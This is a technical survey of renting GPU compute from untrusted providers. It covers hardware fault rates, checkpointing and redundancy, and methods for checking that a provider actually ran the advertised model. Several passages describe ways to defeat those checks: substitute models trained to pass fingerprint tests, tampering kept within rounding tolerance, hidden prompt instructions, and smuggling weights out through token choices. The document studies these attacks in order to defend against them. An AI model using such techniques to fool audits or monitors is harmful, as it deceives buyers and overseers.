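*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. GPU memory caused the most interruptions (22.9%), followed by PCIe devices (18.0%). Numerical errors, including silent data corruption, caused 37 interruptions (5.5%), all of which Meta traced to seven servers. Some of these investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

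Lablup's cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 1,600 GPU-days. Three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server didn't take part in a large job, often because operators had deliberately excluded it. In both fleets, a few bad machines caused a large share of the problems, which is encouraging for a buyer who can test machines and reject some.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* has the largest sample for silent corruption alone. The monitoring system it describes slows training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 220 GPU-years. At that rate, a person renting one such GPU for a month would be very unlikely to encounter an incident, but a job on 10,000 GPUs would encounter one about every eight days. The true rate is higher if the monitor missed any incidents.

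Failure rates are hard to compare because sources define failure differently. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that a server runs an average of 67 hours before failing, but it counts every GPU error as a failure. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues report, a server would interrupt the job once every 435 days.

All these figures come from professional data centres, which have engineered cooling and staff who remove bad machines. Open GPU marketplaces do not appear to publish comparable fault rates. Vast.ai, which lists more than 17,000 GPUs from over 1,400 hosts, calls hardware degradation and host outages "inevitable" in *Why Vast.ai Is Ideal for Mission-Critical Production Systems*, but gives no rate there.

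The closest substitute is the Agora training run, for which Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures in 40 days with about 61 machines connected at a time. That is one departure every four machine-days, roughly a hundred times Meta's interruption rate. Many of the owners who left may have wanted their computers back, so this isn't a fault rate, but it matters to a buyer because the job stops either way.

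### What reliability scores measure

Marketplaces mostly score uptime. RunPod's *Maintenance and reliability* gives a formula, in use as of May 2025, that covers the previous 30 days (43,200 minutes) and doesn't count the first ten minutes of downtime. A machine down for 30 minutes scores (43,200 − 30 + 10) / 43,200 = 99.95%. RunPod withdraws machines that score below 98%, which allows about 14.6 hours of downtime a month. Scheduled maintenance doesn't count as downtime. Clore.ai's *Server Rating System* also treats uptime as the most important factor, and adds credit for rentals completed without problems.

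RunPod's formula gives the same score to a machine with one 30-minute outage and a machine with 30 one-minute outages. The second machine is far worse for a training job that has to restart after each interruption. Uptime also doesn't measure throttling or wrong results, since a machine with corrupt memory can stay online all month.

Vast.ai publishes a reliability score based on a machine's history and separately labels some machines as verified. According to its help page *Understanding Verification*, the label depends on stability and measured performance, but also on the type and number of GPUs and on what renters currently want. A machine with eight RTX 5090s is much more likely to be verified than a machine with one. A healthy machine may therefore remain unverified because few renters want its configuration.

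The research firm SemiAnalysis rates whole companies in its ClusterMAX system. Nanos and colleagues judged 84 providers on ten criteria, including reliability, security and price. They concede that their tests, which last about five days, can't measure reliability at scale over time. They also sent providers the criteria in advance, and some providers rushed to add missing features.

In their separate review, *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel give the marketplace a Bronze rating, the lowest they still recommend, and call its reliability and performance "unpredictable". Their first test machine, in Czechia, worked. Because the marketplace has so many independent hosts, its rating is weak evidence about any particular machine, and the buyer's own acceptance test is better evidence.

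### The chance that a job finishes

Suppose machines fail independently at a constant rate of *r* failures per machine-hour. A job on *n* machines for *t* hours then has an average of *rnt* failures, and the probability of no failures is e^(−*rnt*). The table applies this to three of the fleets. The Lablup rate includes all 23 abnormal endings of training runs, not only hardware faults. These occurred an average of 56.2 hours apart on 60 servers.

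| Fleet | Failures per machine-hour | 1 machine, 1 day | 8 machines, 1 day | 8 machines, 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| B200 cluster (Lablup) | 0.0003 | 99.3% | 94% | 67% |
| Agora (Avraham and colleagues) | 0.01 | 78% | 14% | about 1 in a million |

At Agora's departure rate, renting one machine for a day is a reasonable risk, but a week-long job on eight machines needs a way to handle machines leaving. Choosing hosts with a long record of uptime should reduce the risk, though nobody seems to have published by how much.

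### How often to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state from which it can resume. Saving too often wastes time on saving, while saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. If a save takes time δ, the job saves once every *T*, and failures come an average of *M* apart, then the share of time lost is about

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The second term accounts for the work lost to a failure, which is half an interval's worth on average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the Young/Daly formula for the best interval, *T* = √(2δ*M*).

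In Lablup's main training phase, a save took about 18 seconds and *M* was 56.2 hours. The best interval was therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes and lost 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. Loading the data after each restart also took about half an hour, whatever the interval.

Saving a checkpoint takes longer on home machines because it has to be uploaded; a copy on the provider's own disk can't be used once the provider has left. Suppose each of eight machines uploads 7.5 GB at 100 megabits a second, which takes ten minutes, and one machine leaves every 12 hours, as would happen at Agora's rate. The best interval between checkpoints is then √(2 × 10 × 720) = 120 minutes, and the job loses 17% of its time even before counting restarts. Uploading in the background while the GPU keeps working would recover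 some of this time.

### Three machines instead of one

For inference, a buyer can run copies of the model on several machines and send each request to one that is online. Lin and Zhang calculate that three home machines, each available 90% of the time, are all down at once 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). That gives 99.9% availability, or about 43 minutes of downtime a month.

They warn that real failures are correlated, and even a modest correlation makes it far more likely that all three machines are down at once. Suppose a shared cause, such as a local power cut, a failure at their internet provider, or an evening when all three owners are gaming, takes down all three machines 5% of the time. If each machine is still available 90% of the time overall, it must be down for its own reasons during 5.3% of the remaining time. The chance that all three are down is now 5% + 95% ×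 0.053³, or about 5.01%. Downtime rises from 43 minutes a month to 36 hours, and adding a fourth machine exposed to the same cause would barely reduce it.

Lin and Zhang recommend spreading copies across separate power and network providers and keeping a small amount of stable capacity in reserve. Buyers may struggle to spread copies this way themselves, because a marketplace listing often gives little more than a location, and two listings from the same city could be in the same house. Machines in different countries are safer because they are unlikely to share a power grid. If they are also in distant time zones, their owners will probably want them back at different hours.

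## Checking which model produced an answer

Testing the hardware does not rule out model substitution, in which a provider charges for one model but produces the answers some other way. The provider may use a smaller model, a copy compressed to fewer bits per weight, or a stored reply. It may also run the right model on an altered prompt, such as one with a hidden instruction to recommend a product.

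### Evidence that it happens

Lin and Zhang cite Zhang and colleagues' study of shadow APIs to show that paid sellers make deceptive claims about their models. Models failed 11 of the study's 24 fingerprint tests. Among these failures, the model sold as GPT-5 at two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the one sold as GPT-4o-mini at the third resembled Qwen2.5-7B, also a small open model. Two resellers seem to have answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with the non-reasoning version.

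Four of the 11 failures, however, matched a more expensive model than the buyer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A seller saves no money that way, so test errors or careless routing are more likely explanations. Those explanations are less convincing for the other seven. The team also ran the test on six services it had set up itself, three honest and three that substituted models. The test missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of attempts. At that rate, 24 attempts would produce less than one false alarm on average.

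Passing the fingerprint test doesn't guarantee the quality of the official service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, even though its accuracy on medical questions was less than half that of the official service. Nobody outside those companies knows why. Quality tests can also miss a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%, so a buyer who relied on GPQA would hardly notice if one replaced the other. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, would reveal the swap, because the two models score 3.3% and 14.4% on it, respectively.

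Those resellers dealt mostly in closed models. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, audited five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts and compared the answers, about 500,000 tokens per company, with their own copy of the model. Groq's answers were consistent with its advertised precision of nearly 16 bits, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8 bits. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic diverged more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference, so the audit is not evidence that any of them cheated. Neither study tested anonymous GPU owners.

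### Why checking is cheaper than answering

A language model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each one. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision. A card that reads 1,000 GB a second therefore takes 16 milliseconds per token, or 8 seconds for a 500-token answer, and its processors sit idle for most of that time.

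Because a checker already has the finished answer, it can feed the prompt and all 500 tokens into the model in a single parallel pass, called prefill, and get the activations and next-token probabilities for every position. The amount of arithmetic is the same as before, about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^12 for the answer, but the GPU now reads the weights only once. At 80 trillion operations a second, the pass takes 0.1 seconds, an eightieth of the time it took to write the answer.

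Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TOPLOC* that the advantage is up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues say that prefill often processes 3–5 times as many tokens per second in practice. The estimates probably differ because the advantage depends on how busy the provider is. A provider with many customers can generate a token for each of them every time it reads the weights, so it already spends little GPU time per answer. For such a provider, checking an answer takes perhaps 20–33% of the GPU time needed to generate it, instead of 1%.

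### How TOPLOC compares activations

After the parallel pass, the checker has its own activations and needs the provider's to compare them with. Sending them in full would take a lot of bandwidth. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in its last layer alone, so 32 tokens produce 262 KB at two bytes each. TOPLOC reduces this to 258 bytes:

1. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the last layer's activations and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions.
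2. It encodes them as a polynomial. Just as two points determine a straight line, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. These take 256 bytes, and the remaining two hold a number needed for decoding. A plain list of positions and values would take 768 bytes.
3. The provider sends the polynomial with the answer. A 1,000-token answer needs about 8 KB.
4. The checker runs the model over the prompt and answer in one pass and finds its own 128 largest activations.
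5. It evaluates the polynomial at those positions to recover the provider's values, and compares the two sets.

The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. Small activations often result from adding two large numbers that nearly cancel, so a tiny rounding difference can change most of their digits. Ong and colleagues compared 2,000 answers with their own recalculations. The exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size, matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but for only 91% of all 4,096.

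For 16-bit models, the checker rejects a proof if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects a proof if, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8. Honest runs stayed well within these limits, with worst figures of 28 differing exponents, a mean of 6.3 steps and a median of 4.

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 9B. It generated answers on an A100, a data-centre card, and on one or two RTX 4090s, then checked them on all three setups. Every honest answer passed. A separate test also included Llama 3.1 70B and used 2,000 prompts with answers of 2,048 tokens. Every answer from the wrong model failed, as did every answer produced with a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subject of poverty or praise tacos.

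This perfect record is less conclusive than it looks. The team chose the limits after seeing the errors in its own experiments, so the tests could hardly have produced false alarms. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 2,000 honest answers would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.15%. The substitutions were also fairly obvious. Ong and colleagues concede that 8-bit and 16-bit computation are hard to tell apart unless both sides use the same hardware and software. They also did not test compression of the cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model can avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect minor changes such as weight compression.

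Activation-DiFR is a more sensitive fingerprint. The provider and checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which condenses thousands of activations into as few as two numbers while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The checker then measures the distance between the provider's condensed activations and its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model tested. Detecting an 8-bit cache in that model was harder when the provider used an A100 and the checker an H200. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to do this, compared with 32 for TOPLOC at the same accuracy.

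### Checking how the provider chose the tokens

A larger gap is that both fingerprints show only that the advertised model produces these activations when given this text, not that it generated the text. A provider can generate the answer with a small model, run the advertised model over it once, and send genuine activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

Karvonen and colleagues play the problem down, arguing that a cheating provider still has to run the correct model and so uses the compute it wanted to save. By their own figures, though, the parallel pass takes only a fifth to a third as long as generating the answer normally. If the small model needs a tenth as much GPU time as the advertised one, a forged answer takes 30–43% as much GPU time as an honest one, and anything that speeds up checking also speeds up this forgery.

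Their other method, Token-DiFR, closes the gap by making the randomness reproducible. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Most inference software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so if the buyer sets the seed, the checker can recompute the noise and predict the token.

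Suppose the checker's totals are 5.3 for "red", 5.2 for "blue" and 2.1 for "green". An honest provider should return "red", or occasionally "blue" if rounding reverses the near-tie. Token-DiFR scores the returned token by how far its total falls below the highest, so "red" scores 0, "blue" 0.1 and "green" 3.2. It caps extreme gaps and averages the scores over many tokens. When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match the checker's exactly. A small model's text should contain many large gaps, even if every word is plausible, because the advertised model would have produced different tokens with the same noise.

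The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs on two types of GPU. Each figure is the probability that a batch from a misconfigured provider scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The temperature setting controls how much noise the software adds.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
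|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A few hundred tokens are enough to detect heavy compression, but subtler changes need thousands, and this version of the test cannot reliably detect the small temperature change. Scores are also lower if the checker may wrongly flag only 1% of honest batches; for example, the score for the 8-bit cache at 1,000 tokens drops from 0.98 to 0.72.

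When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, a popular inference program, the answers diverged about as much as those from an 8-bit cache. They left these runs out of the main honest baseline for this model. That choice is defensible, but a provider with the right weights and unusual software could fail the test. A market would therefore have to specify the software as well as the model.

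The checker also needs the model's weights, so the method does not work for buyers of closed models. The provider has to accept a seed from the buyer and use a sampling procedure that the checker can reproduce. Some providers speed up inference by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Checking their output requires a modified test, which the team describes but has not tried.

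A buyer can avoid relying on the seed by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The audit of the five Llama providers used this method. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero and cheat on the rest.

Even with a fixed seed, the provider has a little freedom to choose between two tokens that are nearly tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measures this freedom, because someone stealing a model could use it to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers.

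### Tampering within the tolerance

Any check that tolerates ordinary rounding differences will also tolerate deliberate changes of the same size. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack on systems that split one model across several machines. A malicious machine changes the activations it passes on by no more than rounding would, but chooses the changes to make the model end its answer almost immediately. The activation checks cannot identify the machine responsible. The attack worked on several model families and types of hardware.

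*TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme, considers tampering that changes the answer but barely changes the last layer's activations, the only ones TOPLOC checks. The designers of the existing fingerprints do not appear to have replied to either paper.

One remedy would be to remove the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs in software, so a checker can match a provider's results bit for bit without owning the same card. The provider must record enough about how it ran the job, and its software must avoid certain operations whose order varies from run to run. If both conditions hold, rounding errors are evidence of which hardware and software the provider used.

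### VeriLLM and SVIP

TOPLOC does not specify who does the checking. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has GPU owners check one another. A scheduler splits the model into segments and randomly picks, for each one, a machine to compute the answer and several others to verify it. The verifiers rerun their segment in one parallel pass and commit to their results before they see the provider's numbers. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, then requires them to reveal randomly chosen values. A verifier that skipped the work will probably reveal wrong values and lose its deposit.

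Verifiers also check that the reported token is the one the model ranks highest when they recompute its output. This should expose text from a smaller model, but only if the provider always had to pick the most likely token.

Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at VeriLLM's developer, Gradient, put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference. They report 0.78% for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, but their breakdown of that test lists 33 milliseconds of checking and 1,278 milliseconds of inference, which is 2.6%. If three verifiers each spent 33 milliseconds, the total would be nearly 8%.

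The blockchain fee could matter more. Wang and colleagues estimate it at $0.004 per verification. At Darkbloom's price of $0.07 per million output tokens, a 128-token answer costs less than a thousandth of a cent, so the fee would be about 450 times as much. The network can afford the fee only if it checks a small share of jobs or groups many answers into one check.

VeriLLM's main design also needs a majority of all verifiers in the network to be honest, which is a stronger assumption than the one honest verifier its passage on censorship relies on. A few randomly chosen verifiers can have a dishonest majority even when the whole network does not, so a provider who fails a check can demand a second one by a larger group. One owner with enough forged identities could become the majority of the network. Each identity must put down a deposit, which makes this attack expensive but not impossible.

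The published measurements cover one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an Apple M4 and an RTX 5090. Of 3,584 values compared between honest runs on the two machines, 1,240 matched exactly. When the provider used a compressed copy of the model, only 29 matched. These results make the two cases easy to distinguish, but they provide little evidence about milder compression or other hardware.

SVIP, a 2024 method by Yifan Sun and colleagues, uses a small neural network instead of a direct comparison. The network learns how the advertised model's last-layer activations relate to labels derived from the prompt, and its output serves as the fingerprint. The fingerprint also depends on a secret that the operators change regularly, which is supposed to stop providers from learning to fake it. Ong and colleagues object that a trusted party has to retrain the network, and that a provider could obtain the secret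 by signing up as a customer. Both objections seem serious in a market without vetting, though Ong and colleagues designed a rival method.

### Spot checks of weight files

A simpler test is to ask the provider for random sections of the model's weight files. Chutes does this and also attaches a hash to every token. Both safeguards are the operator's own, and they can establish different things from the published methods above.

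A provider that has stored only 90% of a file passes one random read 90% of the time, but passes 44 only 1% of the time. The reads are short, so 44 of them take almost no work. The deadline for answering must be strict, however, because the weights of open models are public and a provider without the file could otherwise download the requested part.

Even a perfect score shows only that the file is on the disk. A provider can keep a 140 GB model in storage, answer every read correctly and run a smaller model on the GPU. Reading the weights from the GPU's memory would be better evidence, if the checker could trust the software that reads them. If a per-token hash covers only the text and a shared secret, it can show which program handled a token, but not which weights produced it, unless the program is protected from the machine's owner.

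### When the buyer sees only text

Many buyers get no activations and cannot set a seed, but they can send a service many prompts and test whether the answers look as if they came from the advertised model. The test requires a trusted source of reference answers, such as the developer's own service or a copy of the model on the buyer's computer.

An early method was Model Equality Testing, published by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in 2024. It collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from the reference, then compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If both run the same model in the same way, there should be no systematic difference. In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used 600 requests per service, the test missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest services. The substitutions were large, including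 one that replaced GPT-5 with a 9-billion-parameter model.

A 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues measures how highly the reference model ranks the tokens in the service's answer. It uses one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it still does not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the output needed for an audit to at most a few hundred tokens by asking everyday questions that a model can answer with a single token, and comparing how often each answer comes up. Suppose the advertised model answers "seven" 60% of the time when asked for a number from one to ten, and a substitute does so 40% of the time. With 100 answers, chance typically moves the percentage by about 5 points, so a 20-point difference is clear.

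If the seller sends only one request in ten to the substitute, "seven" comes up 58% of the time, and the buyer needs about 10,000 answers to see the 2-point difference equally clearly. A difference a tenth as large takes 100 times as many answers to detect. Light compression is also hard to detect because it shifts each probability only slightly.

Some compressed models are nevertheless easy to spot. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple classifier, based on short sequences of letters, to answers that the Model Equality Testing team had released. It separated 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing with the 8B model. Something other than compression may have contributed to the 70B result, because a comparison between two nearly identical high-precision versions scored 0.37 when it should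 have scored 0.5.

A seller can also use the advertised model only for test requests, which are easy to recognize if the auditor has published its prompts. *One Token Is Enough* counters this by choosing new, ordinary-sounding questions for each audit. It does not claim to stop a seller that trains a cheaper model to imitate the advertised model's answer frequencies.

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) trained substitute models to reproduce another model's fingerprint while remaining useful. The substitutes passed as the original in four text-only tests across three model families, though the experiments did not include the largest models. The developers of those tests do not appear to have replied publicly.

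A seller can sometimes fool a test without training a model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a test based on the average probability the reference model assigns to the answers by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the averages matched. Detection fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still caught the compressed model. A seller can pass a text-only test by matching a set of frequencies, which many different answers can produce. When the buyer sets the seed, usually only one token is correct at each step, and a cheaper model has to predict it every time.

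## Recomputing the work and settling disagreements

Checking an activation fingerprint requires a copy of the model and a GPU to run it on. A buyer who has neither can pay a second untrusted provider to do the same job, then compare the two results. This also works for training, which activation fingerprints don't cover.

### Plain replication

Running a job on two providers costs twice as much as running it on one, and if their results differ, the buyer knows only that something went wrong. A third provider can break the tie, which brings the total to three times the original price. Each provider has to commit to its result before seeing the others', or a lazy one could copy instead of doing the work.

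A majority vote fails when one person controls most of the voters. Suppose one person controls 30% of the identities on a market and the buyer picks three providers at random. The chance that this person controls at least two of the three is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. If identities are free, the same person can keep registering until they hold 90%, and the chance rises to 97.2%.

Honest providers can also lose the vote because their GPUs round differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Multiplying the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) entry by entry and adding the products gives exactly 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S, a newer data-centre card, returns 0. If the buyer compares hashes, two honest providers using these different cards disagree, while two cheats running the same small model on the same type of card match.

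### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in 2013 that a buyer can settle disagreements between providers better through refereed delegation than by a vote. If two providers start from the same state and finish with different results, a referee with very little computing power can find the first step at which they diverged and recompute only that step.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to neural networks. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that is building a permissionless network for machine learning. Suppose two providers each claim to have trained a model for 10,000 steps, and their final weights differ. In the simplest version, the dispute goes like this:

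1. Each provider has hashed its weights after every step. The referee asks both for the hash after step 5,000. If the two hashes match, the providers diverged in the second half of the run, and otherwise in the first half.
2. Each further question halves the range again. Fourteen rounds are enough, because 2^14 is 16,384. Say the providers agree after step 6,203 and disagree after step 6,204.
3. That one step might consist of 5,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications. The same search through the operations takes 13 more rounds, because 2^13 is 8,192.
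4. The referee obtains the inputs to the one operation that is left, recomputes it, and rejects any provider whose output doesn't match.

The referee has asked 27 questions and recomputed one operation out of 50 million.

Verde sends fewer, larger messages. Hashing the full training state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after each of 10,000 steps would take 42 hours. Instead, each provider can save a checkpoint every 100 steps and send the referee all 100 hashes at once. Both providers then rerun only the disputed 100 steps, which adds 1% to their work. The 100 saved copies of the weights take up 3.2 TB at 32 bits per number. Saving the optimizer's state as well, which a provider needs to resume training, brings the total to about three times that. Finally, each provider sends the hashes of all 5,000 operations in one message of about 160 KB.

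The referee often doesn't have to compute anything. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's definition. If they disagree about an input, such as a weight, only the honest provider can produce a Merkle proof that its value was in the checkpoint both had accepted. The referee recomputes the operation only when the dispute is about its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so a buyer with a modest computer can act as referee.

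The method guarantees the right result if at least one of the chosen providers is honest. The person with 30% of the identities now succeeds only if all three picks are theirs, which happens 2.7% of the time instead of 21.6%. The method protects much less against somebody with 90% of the identities, because all three picks are theirs 72.9% of the time. The buyer would need 44 providers to get that below 1%.

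If no provider is honest and they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the buyer accepts it. If they return different wrong results, the referee exposes all but one of the providers and accepts the remaining provider's result.

The honest provider also has to keep its checkpoints and stay online until the dispute ends. Such schemes usually rule against whoever misses a deadline, which is harsh on providers using home machines that often go offline. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay providers for the time they spend on disputes.

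### Making honest machines agree exactly

Without further precautions, the search would stop at the first harmless rounding difference, and the referee would reject an honest provider. *Verde* therefore comes with RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs round in the same places. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and RepOps always adds its terms in the same order, while still letting the GPU compute many entries at once.

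This leaves some of the GPU's processors idle. The table shows how much longer each job took with RepOps than with ordinary software.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | +74% | +258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | +84% | +312% |
| Llama 1B | T4 | +218% | +374% |
| Llama 1B | A100 | +58% | +67% |
| Llama 8B | A100 | +98% | +126% (fine-tuning only) |

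Two providers running Llama 8B with RepOps would together use about four times as much GPU time as one provider without it. This estimate is probably too low, because the tests ran the model with and without RepOps at 32 bits on a single GPU, whereas most providers run language models at 16 bits or fewer, which is much faster. The paper's introduction puts the overhead for large matrix multiplications below 30%, but its measurements show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090.

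Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let GPUs add numbers in any order and remove the resulting differences afterwards. The provider calculates at 64 bits and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. This removes nearly all the discrepancies between GPUs, but a few values lie almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers and can still round differently. If the rounding were to whole numbers, for example, the provider's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

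But the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the provider has 3.0001 and the auditor has 2.9999, both values round to 3, but copying the provider's decision to round down would give the auditor 2. The log marks such values so that the auditor ignores the provider's decision and rounds them itself.

With these logs, an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti produced identical weights in every pairing. The team trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Providers took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and auditors took 1.3–1.7 times as long. Gaming cards do 64-bit arithmetic at 1/32 of their 32-bit speed or less, so a larger model could slow down far more.

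Storage is the bigger problem. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per training step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, a million-token batch would produce 39 GB of log per step, even for this small model. The auditor needed only about 21 of the 92 million entries in each step, but the provider couldn't tell in advance which ones.

Arun and colleagues object to the size of these logs and point out that nothing guarantees rounding differences will stay in the extra bits. They wrongly attribute the storage figure to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The actual model was less than a tenth of that size, which makes their objection stronger.

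A dishonest provider could also choose the logged directions to suit itself. Twenty-one free choices give about two million possible outcomes per step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every outcome still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

### Cheaper exact answers on one type of GPU

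In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation in language models' answers to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

Thinking Machines wrote kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs) that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the kernels gave identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a popular inference program, reduced the loss to about 34%. Such kernels can also slow down other customers' requests. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact repetition cut the whole batch's throughput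 by 56%.

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already give the same result in any batch, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels. Detent fixes the choice of kernel in advance. On H100s running Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67–10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports "minimal performance overhead" for the batch-independent kernels used to train and run the model.

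Detent could be especially useful for audits because it gives the same token probabilities, bit for bit, whether the GPU generates an answer one token at a time or processes the finished text in one parallel pass. Xin and colleagues wanted this for reinforcement learning, but a checker with the same setup should also be able to use the faster parallel pass and require an exact match, leaving no tolerance for a dishonest provider to exploit. *Vosti* (2026) points out that reliable kernels don't help if the server feeds them different inputs, so the scheduler and cache must keep those inputs the same too.

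None of this makes an H100 produce the same results as an A100. The simplest solution is to run both copies of a job on the same type of GPU. Cankaya got identical results from different A100s rented on RunPod and Vast.ai, using unmodified software, as long as the software versions and batch size matched. The provider only has to record the batch size, which is one whole number per pass through the model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by specifying the order of additions in a short descriptor, so that two machines can be set to use the same order beforehand. Its kernels matched Nvidia's closed matrix library bit for bit on three types of data-centre GPU.

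The referee doesn't need that type of GPU either. Like Cankaya's work, Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Doing this for a whole training run would be far too slow, but a Verde referee recomputes only one operation. Having the providers use the same type of GPU and the referee emulate the disputed operation could therefore replace RepOps with little loss of speed. Nobody appears to have built that combination yet, and the referee would need another method for operations other than matrix multiplication, which Hawkeye doesn't cover.

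### Results that stand unless challenged

Refereed delegation at least doubles the cost, even when everyone is honest. Optimistic schemes avoid this by paying one provider and accepting the result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. *opML* (2024) applied this idea to machine learning after the blockchains Arbitrum and Optimism had used it for ordinary transactions. A challenger reruns the job, and if the results differ, the two sides search for the disputed step much as in Verde. Both sides put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits it.

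The buyer gets the answer immediately, but it isn't final until the challenge period ends. *Fortytwo* (2025) gives seven days as typical and concludes that this rules out most practical applications. That seems too strong, because a buyer who wants ten thousand reviews translated can use the translations at once and hold back the payment for a week. The delay is an obstacle, though, when the answer triggers something irreversible, such as a payment to somebody else.

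Seven days is far longer than needed to check a chatbot's reply, which a challenger can rerun in seconds, but it may be too short for training. A challenger with similar hardware would need a week to repeat a week-long run, so they would have to start before the original run finishes.

The scheme also needs somebody to check the answers. *Fortytwo* cites ORA, a service that has processed millions of answers this way without a successful attack. That record is weak evidence, because a wrong answer that nobody challenged would not appear in it. Challengers must also be able to see the job, which makes open challenges a poor fit for confidential prompts. *opp/ai* (2024) raises this privacy problem.

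### Accepting small differences

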